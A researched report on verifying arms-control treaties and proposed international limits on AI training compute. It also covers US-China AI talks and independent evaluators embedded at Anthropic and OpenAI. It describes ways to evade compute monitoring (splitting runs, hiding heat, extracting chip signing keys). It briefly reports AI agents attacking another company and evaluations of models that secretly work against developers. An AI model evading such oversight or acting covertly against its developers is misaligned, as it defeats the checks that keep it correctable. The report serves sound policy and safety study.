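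### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. A nationwide defence would need huge radars that take five to seven years to build, so a new radar in the wrong place would be an early sign of a violation.

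In July 1983 American intelligence analysts identified a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. One of its two buildings eventually stood about 82 m high. A declassified CIA report estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years before the analysts found it.

Nobody disputed what the satellites had photographed. Whether the radar broke the treaty depended on its purpose, because the treaty didn't restrict radars that track satellites. Soviet officials said the radar would track satellites, and that nobody could judge it until it was working. But its design, location and direction were poorly suited to that job, and even critics of the Reagan administration's compliance policy didn't believe the explanation. In January 1984 the administration reported to Congress that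 the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped "almost certainly".

American agencies agreed that the radar broke the treaty but disagreed about how much the violation mattered. The Pentagon stressed that the radar might be part of a future nationwide defence, while CIA officials thought it could provide early warning of an American attack, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986).

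The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but it consisted of the two parties and could settle nothing unless both agreed. The United States raised the radar there in autumn 1983 without resolving the issue. From 1985 ministers and leaders handled the dispute. The Soviet side offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and England, which it said were also illegal. The Americans replied that those radars were older than the treaty and that the treaty allowed their modernisation.

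In September 1987 the Soviet Union let members of Congress visit the site, and they took more than 1,000 photographs. They thought the radar was meant for early warning and was badly suited to tracking satellites or directing a missile defence. They also thought construction had not gone far enough to be a violation, which contradicted their own government. The visit helped to clarify what the radar was for, but it started a new argument about when construction breaks the rule.

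Soviet officials already knew that the radar broke the treaty. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote in an internal note that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty. Hoffman (2010) published the note with other papers from Katayev's collection in *The Glasnost tours*. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets determined not to make one.

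Mikhail Gorbachev told President Bush in September 1989 that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reported that on 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated" the treaty. Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo in November 1987 on how to bargain over the radar. Workers began to dismantle it in May 1990.

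It is hard to say how much the American response achieved. Washington never accepted anything less than dismantling, but for years it threatened little. President Reagan called compliance an essential condition for new treaties in March 1987, then signed the INF Treaty nine months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that his government became firmer in August 1988. It said no treaty on long-range missiles was possible while the radar stood, and it considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the ABM Treaty. But Gorbachev also wanted better relations and lower military spending, and the National Institute for Public Policy credits both his aims and American persistence for the outcome.

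The decision to build the radar fits Iklé's argument better than the decision to dismantle it does. Former Soviet officials say a legal site farther north would have required expensive construction on permafrost. They knew Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty and expected the Americans to notice, but thought Washington would treat the violation as a technicality.

### A missile whose range nobody could see

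The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was harder to judge because it concerned the missile's range rather than its location. The American government first briefed Congress on its concerns in late 2011. In July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Congressional Research Service (2014) pointed out that the government neither described the missile nor cited any evidence in its accusation. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's foreign ministry replied on 28 July that "absolutely no proof has been provided".

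The United States repeated the charge every year and confirmed in March 2017 that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. It did not confirm the missile's Russian name until that December. In late November 2018, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave what The Diplomat (2018) describes as the most detailed American account until then. He said Russia had flown the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one.

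Each kind of test could be legal on its own. The treaty let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, and it did not cover ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 km. Using the same missile for both was the violation, so the Americans needed good evidence that it was the same one. Publishing the flight data might have shown Russia how well American sensors could track a missile and how to hide the next test.

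Russia denied the charge throughout and said the missile could fly no farther than 480 km. It also accused the United States of using armed drones that were really banned cruise missiles, testing missile defences with target rockets that resembled banned missiles, and, most seriously, placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States answered that the launchers in Romania could not do so, but it fired a cruise missile from a similar launcher on land 16 days after the treaty ended. This test makes the Russian concern more understandable, though it doesn't prove that the Romanian launchers broke the treaty. Even if all three accusations had been true, they would not have made the 9M729 legal.

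The two governments discussed the missile in more than 30 meetings, according to VOA. Two were sessions of the treaty's commission, where Russia, as a party, could block any finding. Nobody could demand an inspection, because the treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. On 23 January 2019 Russian officers displayed what they said was the missile at a park outside Moscow, but the dispute was about its range, which a display could not establish.

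NATO's governments had endorsed the American finding in December 2018. Their endorsement is fairly good evidence for the finding, since several of them had wanted to save the treaty, but the public still couldn't check the underlying data. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Washington had also restricted trade with two Russian companies and begun research on a missile of its own. By Iklé's standard, the American response was mostly restorative. Russia kept its missile and was now free to build more.

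### Syria's changing declaration

In Syria's case, neither the accuser nor the accused controlled the investigation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avert American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Its decision is unusually clear evidence that a threatened response can work, at least for the chemicals Syria declared and gave up.

Syria did not give the OPCW a complete declaration of its chemical weapons programme. Samples that inspectors took at some sites contained traces of chemicals Syria had not listed, and the government's explanations kept changing. From 2014 inspectors recorded 26 unresolved issues. They pursued these issues for years through questions, interviews and more samples, and in 2023 the OPCW still said it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000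 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

Meanwhile, other investigators examined chemical attacks in the Syrian war. An OPCW fact-finding mission could say whether somebody had used a toxic chemical, but not who had used it. A joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations named the attackers until November 2017, when Russia vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted to give the job of identifying attackers to the organization's own staff. By January 2026, these investigators had issued five reports on seven attacks and attributed most of the attacks to Syrian government forces.

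The investigators ask whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that a party was responsible. That standard requires more than suspicion but less than the proof needed for a criminal conviction, which seems right for a body that can name a state but can't put anyone in prison. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, a penalty that a government fighting for its survival had little reason to care about.

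The government that replaced Assad's in December 2024 has been far more cooperative, and the OPCW has kept staff in Syria continuously since November 2025. After the discoveries of May 2026, Syria corrected its declaration in June to add a production facility, two storage facilities and some munitions. OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, though Defence24 notes that the bombs were unfilled.

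Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. Eighteen suspects, including senior officers, are in custody awaiting proceedings before a special court. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in early November 2026 inspectors found more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. Defence24 counted 19 of the 26 issues as still open in August. The open issues may involve large quantities of chemicals.

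The discoveries show that inspectors were right to reject the old declaration, although they couldn't prove where the missing weapons were. The new government probably found it easier to correct the declaration because it could blame its predecessor. Gorbachev had also inherited the radar. Leaders who ordered a violation themselves have more to lose by admitting it.

### Who should decide?

These disputes went to bodies with different rules:

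| Who judges | What a decision requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The two parties, in the ABM and INF commissions | Both must agree | The accused can block a finding |
| OPCW investigators | Evidence that meets their standard | They cannot impose a penalty |
| OPCW member states | A two-thirds majority | Governments may vote with their allies |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | A permanent member can protect itself or a friend |

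A technical body is best placed to establish the facts, because it can publish its methods and its staff don't have to defend a foreign policy. It can often apply the rule too. But it can't decide whether to impose sanctions or leave a treaty, which depends on what sacrifices governments are willing to make. Roberts adds that many governments have little interest in making sacrifices over a violation that doesn't threaten them. In the 1990s, for example, Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme and East Asian states did little about Iraq.

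An accuser that judges alone can act faster, but it also has reasons to stay quiet. In a 2026 essay, the National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the arms control process. The United States signed the INF Treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar still stood, which fits that description. But the treaty also removed thousands of missiles, and forgoing that to punish the Soviet Union for one unfinished radar would have been a poor trade.

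### Secret evidence and false accusations

A false accusation can harm an honest country and make the accuser's next warning less believable. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic weapons, called "Yellow Rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. It failed to build support for the claim, and some scientists argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Roberts writes that many allied governments concluded they couldn't rely on American evidence. In 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan and failed to convince critics that the factory had made weapons. American claims about mobile laboratories in Iraq further damaged the country's credibility in 2003.

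Governments can't avoid the problem by publishing everything, since this could expose an informant or show a violator how to hide. They can show allies the data privately, as the United States did with the 9M729, but the accused will still say there is no proof. If the accused lets inspectors in, a better option is to give them a location and let them collect their own evidence, which they can show to others.

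### When a state refuses inspectors

A refusal to admit inspectors is evidence of a violation, but it is weaker evidence the more often honest states would also refuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and that 80% of cheating states would refuse. If 20% of honest states would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 50%. If 60% of honest states would refuse, perhaps because they fear air strikes, as Iran says it does, the probability rises only to 25%.

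Treaties can avoid some of this guesswork by defining refusal as a breach in advance. An accuser then has to prove only that inspectors had a right to enter and the host kept them out, whatever the site contains. When the United States accused Russia of violating New START by refusing inspections, it needed no secret evidence, and it still thought Russia was probably within the warhead limit.

The definition needs a deadline and a short list of acceptable reasons for delay, such as unexploded bombs at the site. It should also allow managed access, so that an honest host can protect its secrets without refusing inspection. If most honest hosts take that option, a refusal is both a breach and stronger evidence of cheating. Governments still have to agree on the response. They failed to do so over Iraq in 2003, even though the Security Council had declared in advance that a failure to cooperate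 would be a further breach.

The penalty for refusing inspection also has to be large enough. A state that is hiding a weapon will always keep inspectors out if it loses 9 when they find the weapon but only 2 when it refuses.

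## Verifying limits on AI computing between states

No treaty limits how much computing power a country may use to train an AI model, so no country has yet had to decide whether to let inspectors check. Researchers have still worked out in some detail what inspectors would count, which in most proposals is compute, measured by the number of operations that chips carry out.

Trained models would be very hard to count because a model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it onto a few hard drives. But the chips used to train models are physical objects, and few factories can make the best ones. These factories need machines from a Dutch company, ASML, to print the finest circuits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could count the machines at a factory to estimate how many chips it can produce.

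Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, much as launchers were a proxy for warheads under SALT I. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability, and the relationship between compute and ability changes as methods improve.

### How big is a large training run?

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, usually written as 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the largest models of 2024 were trained with about a tenth as many operations.

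Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they reach 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, which gives

chips needed = 10^26 / (7.8 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 32,000

Each chip draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The whole run therefore needs about 45 MW, roughly the average power use of 35,000 American homes.

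Newer chips reduce these numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell generation is roughly 2.5 times as fast as the H100, and each chip draws about 2 kW in total, so the same run needs about 12,900 chips and 26 MW. Chips can also roughly double their speed by calculating with less precise numbers, so a treaty would have to define which operations count. A state evading the limit could also spread the run over a year, using about 7,900 H100s and 11 MW.

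A data centre of this size is hard to hide completely. Wasil and colleagues think infrared satellite images are particularly promising, because chips give off a lot of heat. But they note that a state could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake, or putting it inside a power plant. Heat and power can at best show that a large data centre exists, not whether its chips are training a banned model or recommending videos.

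### From chip lists to reruns

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic procedure in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. He proposed that chips record samples of their work, that developers keep enough information to explain these records, and that governments track chips so that nobody can build up a secret stock. With the additions of later researchers, a full check would go roughly like this:

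1. Each government declares its AI chips by serial number and location.
2. Inspectors visit data centres to confirm that the chips are there, and install cameras to show if any leave.
3. Each chip regularly saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory, in a record that reveals tampering.
4. The operator declares the work that produced these fingerprints, and keeps the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model.
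5. Inspectors choose parts of the declared work at random and rerun them to see whether they get the same results.

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The operator must hand over the fingerprints before learning which parts the inspectors will rerun, just as a Russian missile base had to state its warhead numbers before American inspectors chose a missile.

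Rerunning a sample of the training takes much less compute than repeating all of it. Suppose the operator saves 1,000 intermediate versions of a model during training. Inspectors load one version, train it on the declared data up to the next save point, and compare the result with the version the operator saved there. If 5% of the 1,000 segments are false, 45 reruns have a 90% chance of finding at least one, by the sampling formula. That takes 4.5% of the original compute, or about 1,450 chips for 90 days.

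Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors can make even an honest rerun come out slightly different. Inspectors have to allow a margin of error, and a cheat can try to hide something within it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also warn that an operator could design code and data to fool partial reruns, and they list tests for this among the open research problems.

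A rerun also requires the model, the data and the code, which developers want to keep secret, so it would have to take place in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order".

### How many chips inspectors must check

If a country declares 1,000,000 chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a banned run, a randomly chosen chip has a 3.2% chance of being one of those 32,000. The chance that 71 random checks all miss is 0.968^71, or just under 10%. So 71 checks have a 90% chance of finding the run, and 142 have a 99% chance.

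A smaller hidden run needs more checks:

| Hidden run among 1,000,000 declared chips | Chips used | Power | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips, 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 71 |
| Newer chips, 90 days | 12,900 | 26 MW | about 180 |
| Older chips, one year | 7,900 | 11 MW | about 290 |
| Older chips, 90 days, with methods that need a tenth of the compute | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | about 720 |

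Even 720 checks a year would be modest, since the IAEA carried out more than 2,000 inspections in 1987 and inspectors could check many chips in one visit. These figures apply only if each chip's record covers the whole period. If a check showed only what one chip did on one randomly chosen day of the year, inspectors would need about 290 checks to find the 90-day run on older chips.

Drawing a big enough sample is therefore much easier than making sure that every chip is on the list and that the records are accurate.

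### Chips that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart would keep the list complete by following chips from the factory instead of searching the world for secret data centres. They think such centres may be hard to detect, but that the supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

Watching the factories works only if inspectors also know what happens to old chips. Suppose 5% of a country's million chips fail each year. The government could report 50,000 as scrapped and secretly keep 32,000 working ones. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips or watch workers destroy them. They would also have to find the many chips that companies sold before tracking began, some of which smugglers may have moved.

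Factory records from outside China are less useful because China also makes its own chips. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has a reason to say so, because his government wants its export restrictions to look effective. But China could still do a banned run on slower chips if it had enough of them, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

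A chip and its user may also be in different countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted the chips that Chinese companies could rent in data centres abroad. A treaty that counted only the chips in China and the United States would miss chips rented elsewhere. War on the Rocks therefore notes that a working system would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

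Chips could report their own location. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away. The chip could delay its answer to seem farther away, but it couldn't make the signal travel faster. Several servers around the world could narrow down its position without revealing the exact building. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap device near Singapore and move the chip elsewhere.

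### Can a chip vouch for its own records?

In confidential computing, a chip encrypts the data it works on so that even the owner of the data centre can't read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Two governments could agree on a program that compares a declared training run with the records and reports only whether they match. Each could then use the signed statement to check that the chip had run this program.

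Nvidia's recent AI chips already offer this mode. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that it slowed an H100 by less than 7% for typical questions to a language model, and almost not at all for the largest models they tried. Training could slow down more, because thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

Security is a bigger problem than speed. Baker and colleagues point out that the parties may not trust the supplier. China would have to accept signatures from American-designed chips, and the United States would have to accept them from Chinese chips. The owner of a data centre can also attack the hardware directly. In 2025 academic researchers extracted signing keys from protected Intel processors, on which Nvidia's protection partly depends, with equipment costing less than $1,000, and a government could spend far more.

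Wasil and colleagues mention a precedent that is also discouraging. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia soon mistakenly released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had programs that bypassed it. Those miners were trying to make money and had far fewer resources than a state.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. Unlike the warhead tests, they would prove a claim about a calculation, namely that a particular model came from the declared code and data. A false proof would be practically impossible to construct.

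These proofs currently take far too long to produce. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that proving a single training step took 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Checking the proof took only about an eighth of a second. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times as large. If the time grew only in proportion to size, proving one step on the same machine would take almost three years, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Using more machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total work. A proof about one training run also can't show what the country's other chips were doing.

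### What cameras and cables can do instead

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to the building where chips are kept can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors can use a camera to monitor a chip that can't reliably report its location, and they can restrict what a chip is able to do if its records can't be trusted.

Their most practical idea is to limit how fast data can travel over the cables between groups of chips. In a large training run, chips must keep exchanging the updates they have calculated for the model, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to the outside.

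Suppose that connection carries one gigabit a second. Text from the whole group might use less than 1% of it. But one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about four and a half hours to send. If the training run needed 100,000 such updates, the transfers alone would take about 50 years. Inspectors would have to check the wiring and watch for new cables, but they wouldn't need to see any code. Developers are finding ways to exchange updates less often and to compress them, so the limit would have to become stricter over time.

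Inspectors could also measure a data centre's power use from outside the chips and compare it with the declared work. Over 90 days, a million chips provide 2.16 billion chip-hours, and the hidden run needs about 69 million of them, or 3.2%. This method has the same weakness as a plutonium plant's accounts, because inspectors would have to match almost 97% of the hours to declared work before they could rule out the run, and an operator could exaggerate how long its legal jobs take.

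Another option is to attach a secure processor to each chip already in use. The processor could save parts of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also think such devices could work with older chips, but say the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

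Guards, cameras and visits bring foreign inspectors close to computers that may also do military work, which raises the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Better verification technology might make an agreement more acceptable, even where physical access would detect cheating equally well.

### What could start now

The main proposals agree that people and ordinary inspections could start sooner than chips that report on themselves:

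| Proposal | What it would detect | What could start soon | What needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, 2023 | Banned training on thousands of specialised chips | A limited inspection system that can grow | Private, secure and affordable checks on chips |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Unauthorised training runs and data centres | Satellites, informants, customs and financial records | Chips that report their use and resist tampering |
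| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Unlisted chips, large training runs and false test results | Counting chips, cameras, interviews | Trusted data centres, secure add-on processors |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Declared and undeclared violations that use thousands of chips for months | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Secure chips, devices that read network traffic, power sensors |

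Estimates of cost are rough. Baker estimated in 2023 that data centre inspections would be about as expensive and disruptive as nuclear safeguards, or less so. He assumed that nobody could get around the rules by using ordinary consumer chips. Developing and making the chips is a separate cost, which he thought could stay acceptable if the rules covered only large-scale computing. Wasil and colleagues expect that some chip features could be ready quickly and others would take several years.

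Baker's 2023 proposal relied on mechanisms built into chips. In 2025 he and his colleagues described six separate layers of verification, only one of which uses security features in chips. Two others use devices outside the chip that read network traffic or measure things like power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

If each of the six verification layers had an independent 30% chance of revealing a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and without those two layers the chance falls to 76%. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10 to 30% of penalties. Such rewards might work well in California but much less well in a country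 where an informant's family could go to prison.

The agreement among these researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they drew on each other's work. Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for some of their ideas, and Scher and Thiergart referred to the six-layer study before it was published. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they concede that states could probably get around the chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers would still have to turn these answers into devices that can withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

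### Ways around a compute limit

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, a hidden run needs only 3,200 of the older chips and 4.5 MW. Baker proposes lowering the limit as methods improve. That could work for some years, but a lower limit would bring more companies and universities under inspection. A country that discovered a better method would also have a reason to keep it secret, so the other side wouldn't know the limit had become too high. Because of these problems, a compute limit would probably be more effective at slowing a race than at stopping it.

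A cheat could also divide a run among several sites. A random sample of declared chips would be just as likely to include some of the run's 32,000 chips, but the cheat could exploit a treaty exemption for small sites. If data centres with fewer than 5,000 chips were exempt, seven sites of about 4,600 could together do the run, provided the connections between them were fast enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. If the sites belonged to different companies or were in different countries, inspectors would also have to work out who was responsible.

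The computing used to run models is harder to limit than the computing used to train them. Many models now improve their answers by working through a problem for minutes or hours, and developers use large numbers of these answers to train the next model. A country could obey a limit on training and still run thousands of copies of a permitted model on chips with slow outside connections, which the cable rule would allow.

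Of all the objections, this one has the weakest reply. Baker and colleagues respond by covering large-scale use as well as training. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping powerful models inside closely guarded data centres and monitoring every copy. These measures could reveal very large operations, but they fail if somebody smuggles out a copy, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Wasil and colleagues leave the problem to future research.

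### When proof of compliance leaks secrets

Even a narrow report can reveal more than intended. War on the Rocks gives the example of a laboratory that regularly certifies how much compute it has used. A rival could compare these totals with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers to work out when the laboratory runs its experiments. Records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. A rival can also store the reports and study them years later with better AI.

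The article's main argument is that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Better AI helps inspectors notice a banned run, but it also helps them extract secrets from honest reports. Governments then want to release less information, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand stricter checks.

The article proposes separating proof of compliance from all other information before the proof leaves the country, and letting the inspected side verify what the inspectors collected and kept. A jointly run office could receive narrow reports, compare them with chip lists and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. Whether this would work against a hostile government "remains conjecture", according to the article.

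Less frequent reports would protect more secrets but might arrive too late. The hypothetical treaty described in War on the Rocks is meant to give each country early warning of the other's large training runs. If governments reported once every three months, a 90-day run that began just after one report could be nearly finished by the next. A weekly yes or no would give earlier warning and reveal less than a full record of compute, though the answers would still show when large runs began.

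Whether a country would want such a deal also depends on how it expects the competition to go. Two countries that expect to stay roughly level each gain from knowing what the other is doing, but a country that thinks a short lead could become permanent has less reason to give its rival warning that it is pulling ahead.

### Talks without inspections

The United States and China have discussed AI at a high level since 2023, and in November 2024 they agreed to keep it out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. At an earlier meeting in Switzerland, American officials wanted to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but the Chinese side turned the conversation to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that China tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough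 force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

Interest revived in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic developed a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed the US and Chinese governments. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents in September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the system later that month, along with a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. They include no inspections or limits on compute.

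The AI incident channel that the US and China plan depends on each government telling the other what went wrong. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Nobody would check whether a government had passed them all on. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

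Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or how they would apply.

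*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military agreement would work in practice. The agreement would be extremely hard to verify. Counting chips wouldn't help, because the same computer can advise a commander or replace one. Even an inspector in the command room might not be able to tell whether an officer had made a decision or just approved whatever the computer suggested.

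Negotiators will find it difficult to keep chip controls out of any future talks about inspections. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American rule of 16 November. A complete list of China's chips would show the United States which ones had reached China despite American restrictions, and perhaps how. China would therefore have a reason to withhold the list even if it planned to obey a compute limit.

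Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the two countries can manage. Baker's history of nuclear treaties gives a little more reason for hope, since every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's declared nuclear facilities. The United States and China could begin by exchanging the locations of their largest data centres, which satellites can partly check. Nearly every country discloses where its nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles.

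## Inspecting AI companies from the inside

A company can let inspectors in without a treaty, and two American AI developers began doing so in autumn 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay and promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that promise and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic opened its systems to a first team in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

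Under these agreements, outsiders see confidential material and the public sees their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic can turn its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

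### The terms

Anthropic's most open agreement is with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, and for a 2025 review it relied on internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions, and interviews. An evaluator who works that way has to know what to ask for, whereas one who works in the company's office with access to its systems may find a document nobody mentioned.

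Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

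OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a narrower task, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the computations inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

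Three of the agreements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **What they can see** | Most systems that Anthropic's risk teams use, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, with selected tests and many transcripts |
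| **Talks with employees** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with the same exceptions | Free with approved employees; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Not among the published terms |
| **Redactions** | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR may dispute them in public | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
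| **Other limits on publishing** | No veto | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges these limits and says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The two organizations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

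The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious restriction. A developer's newest models are often unreleased, and OpenAI's agents were still in an internal test when they attacked another company in July 2026. Transluce can study at least one unreleased model and report what it finds to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public.

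METR's subject at OpenAI is narrow, but within the chosen training run it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It will also be working inside two direct competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each must trust it not to pass secrets to the other. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR isolates its team at Anthropic from the rest of its staff. This protects Anthropic, but it also means the team can't easily ask colleagues to check its work.

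### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what the public can expect from such access. METR investigated how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. The work began in August, before the October agreement, and Anthropic regards it as separate from the embedded evaluations. As in those evaluations, though, METR received deep access in exchange for publishing its conclusions.

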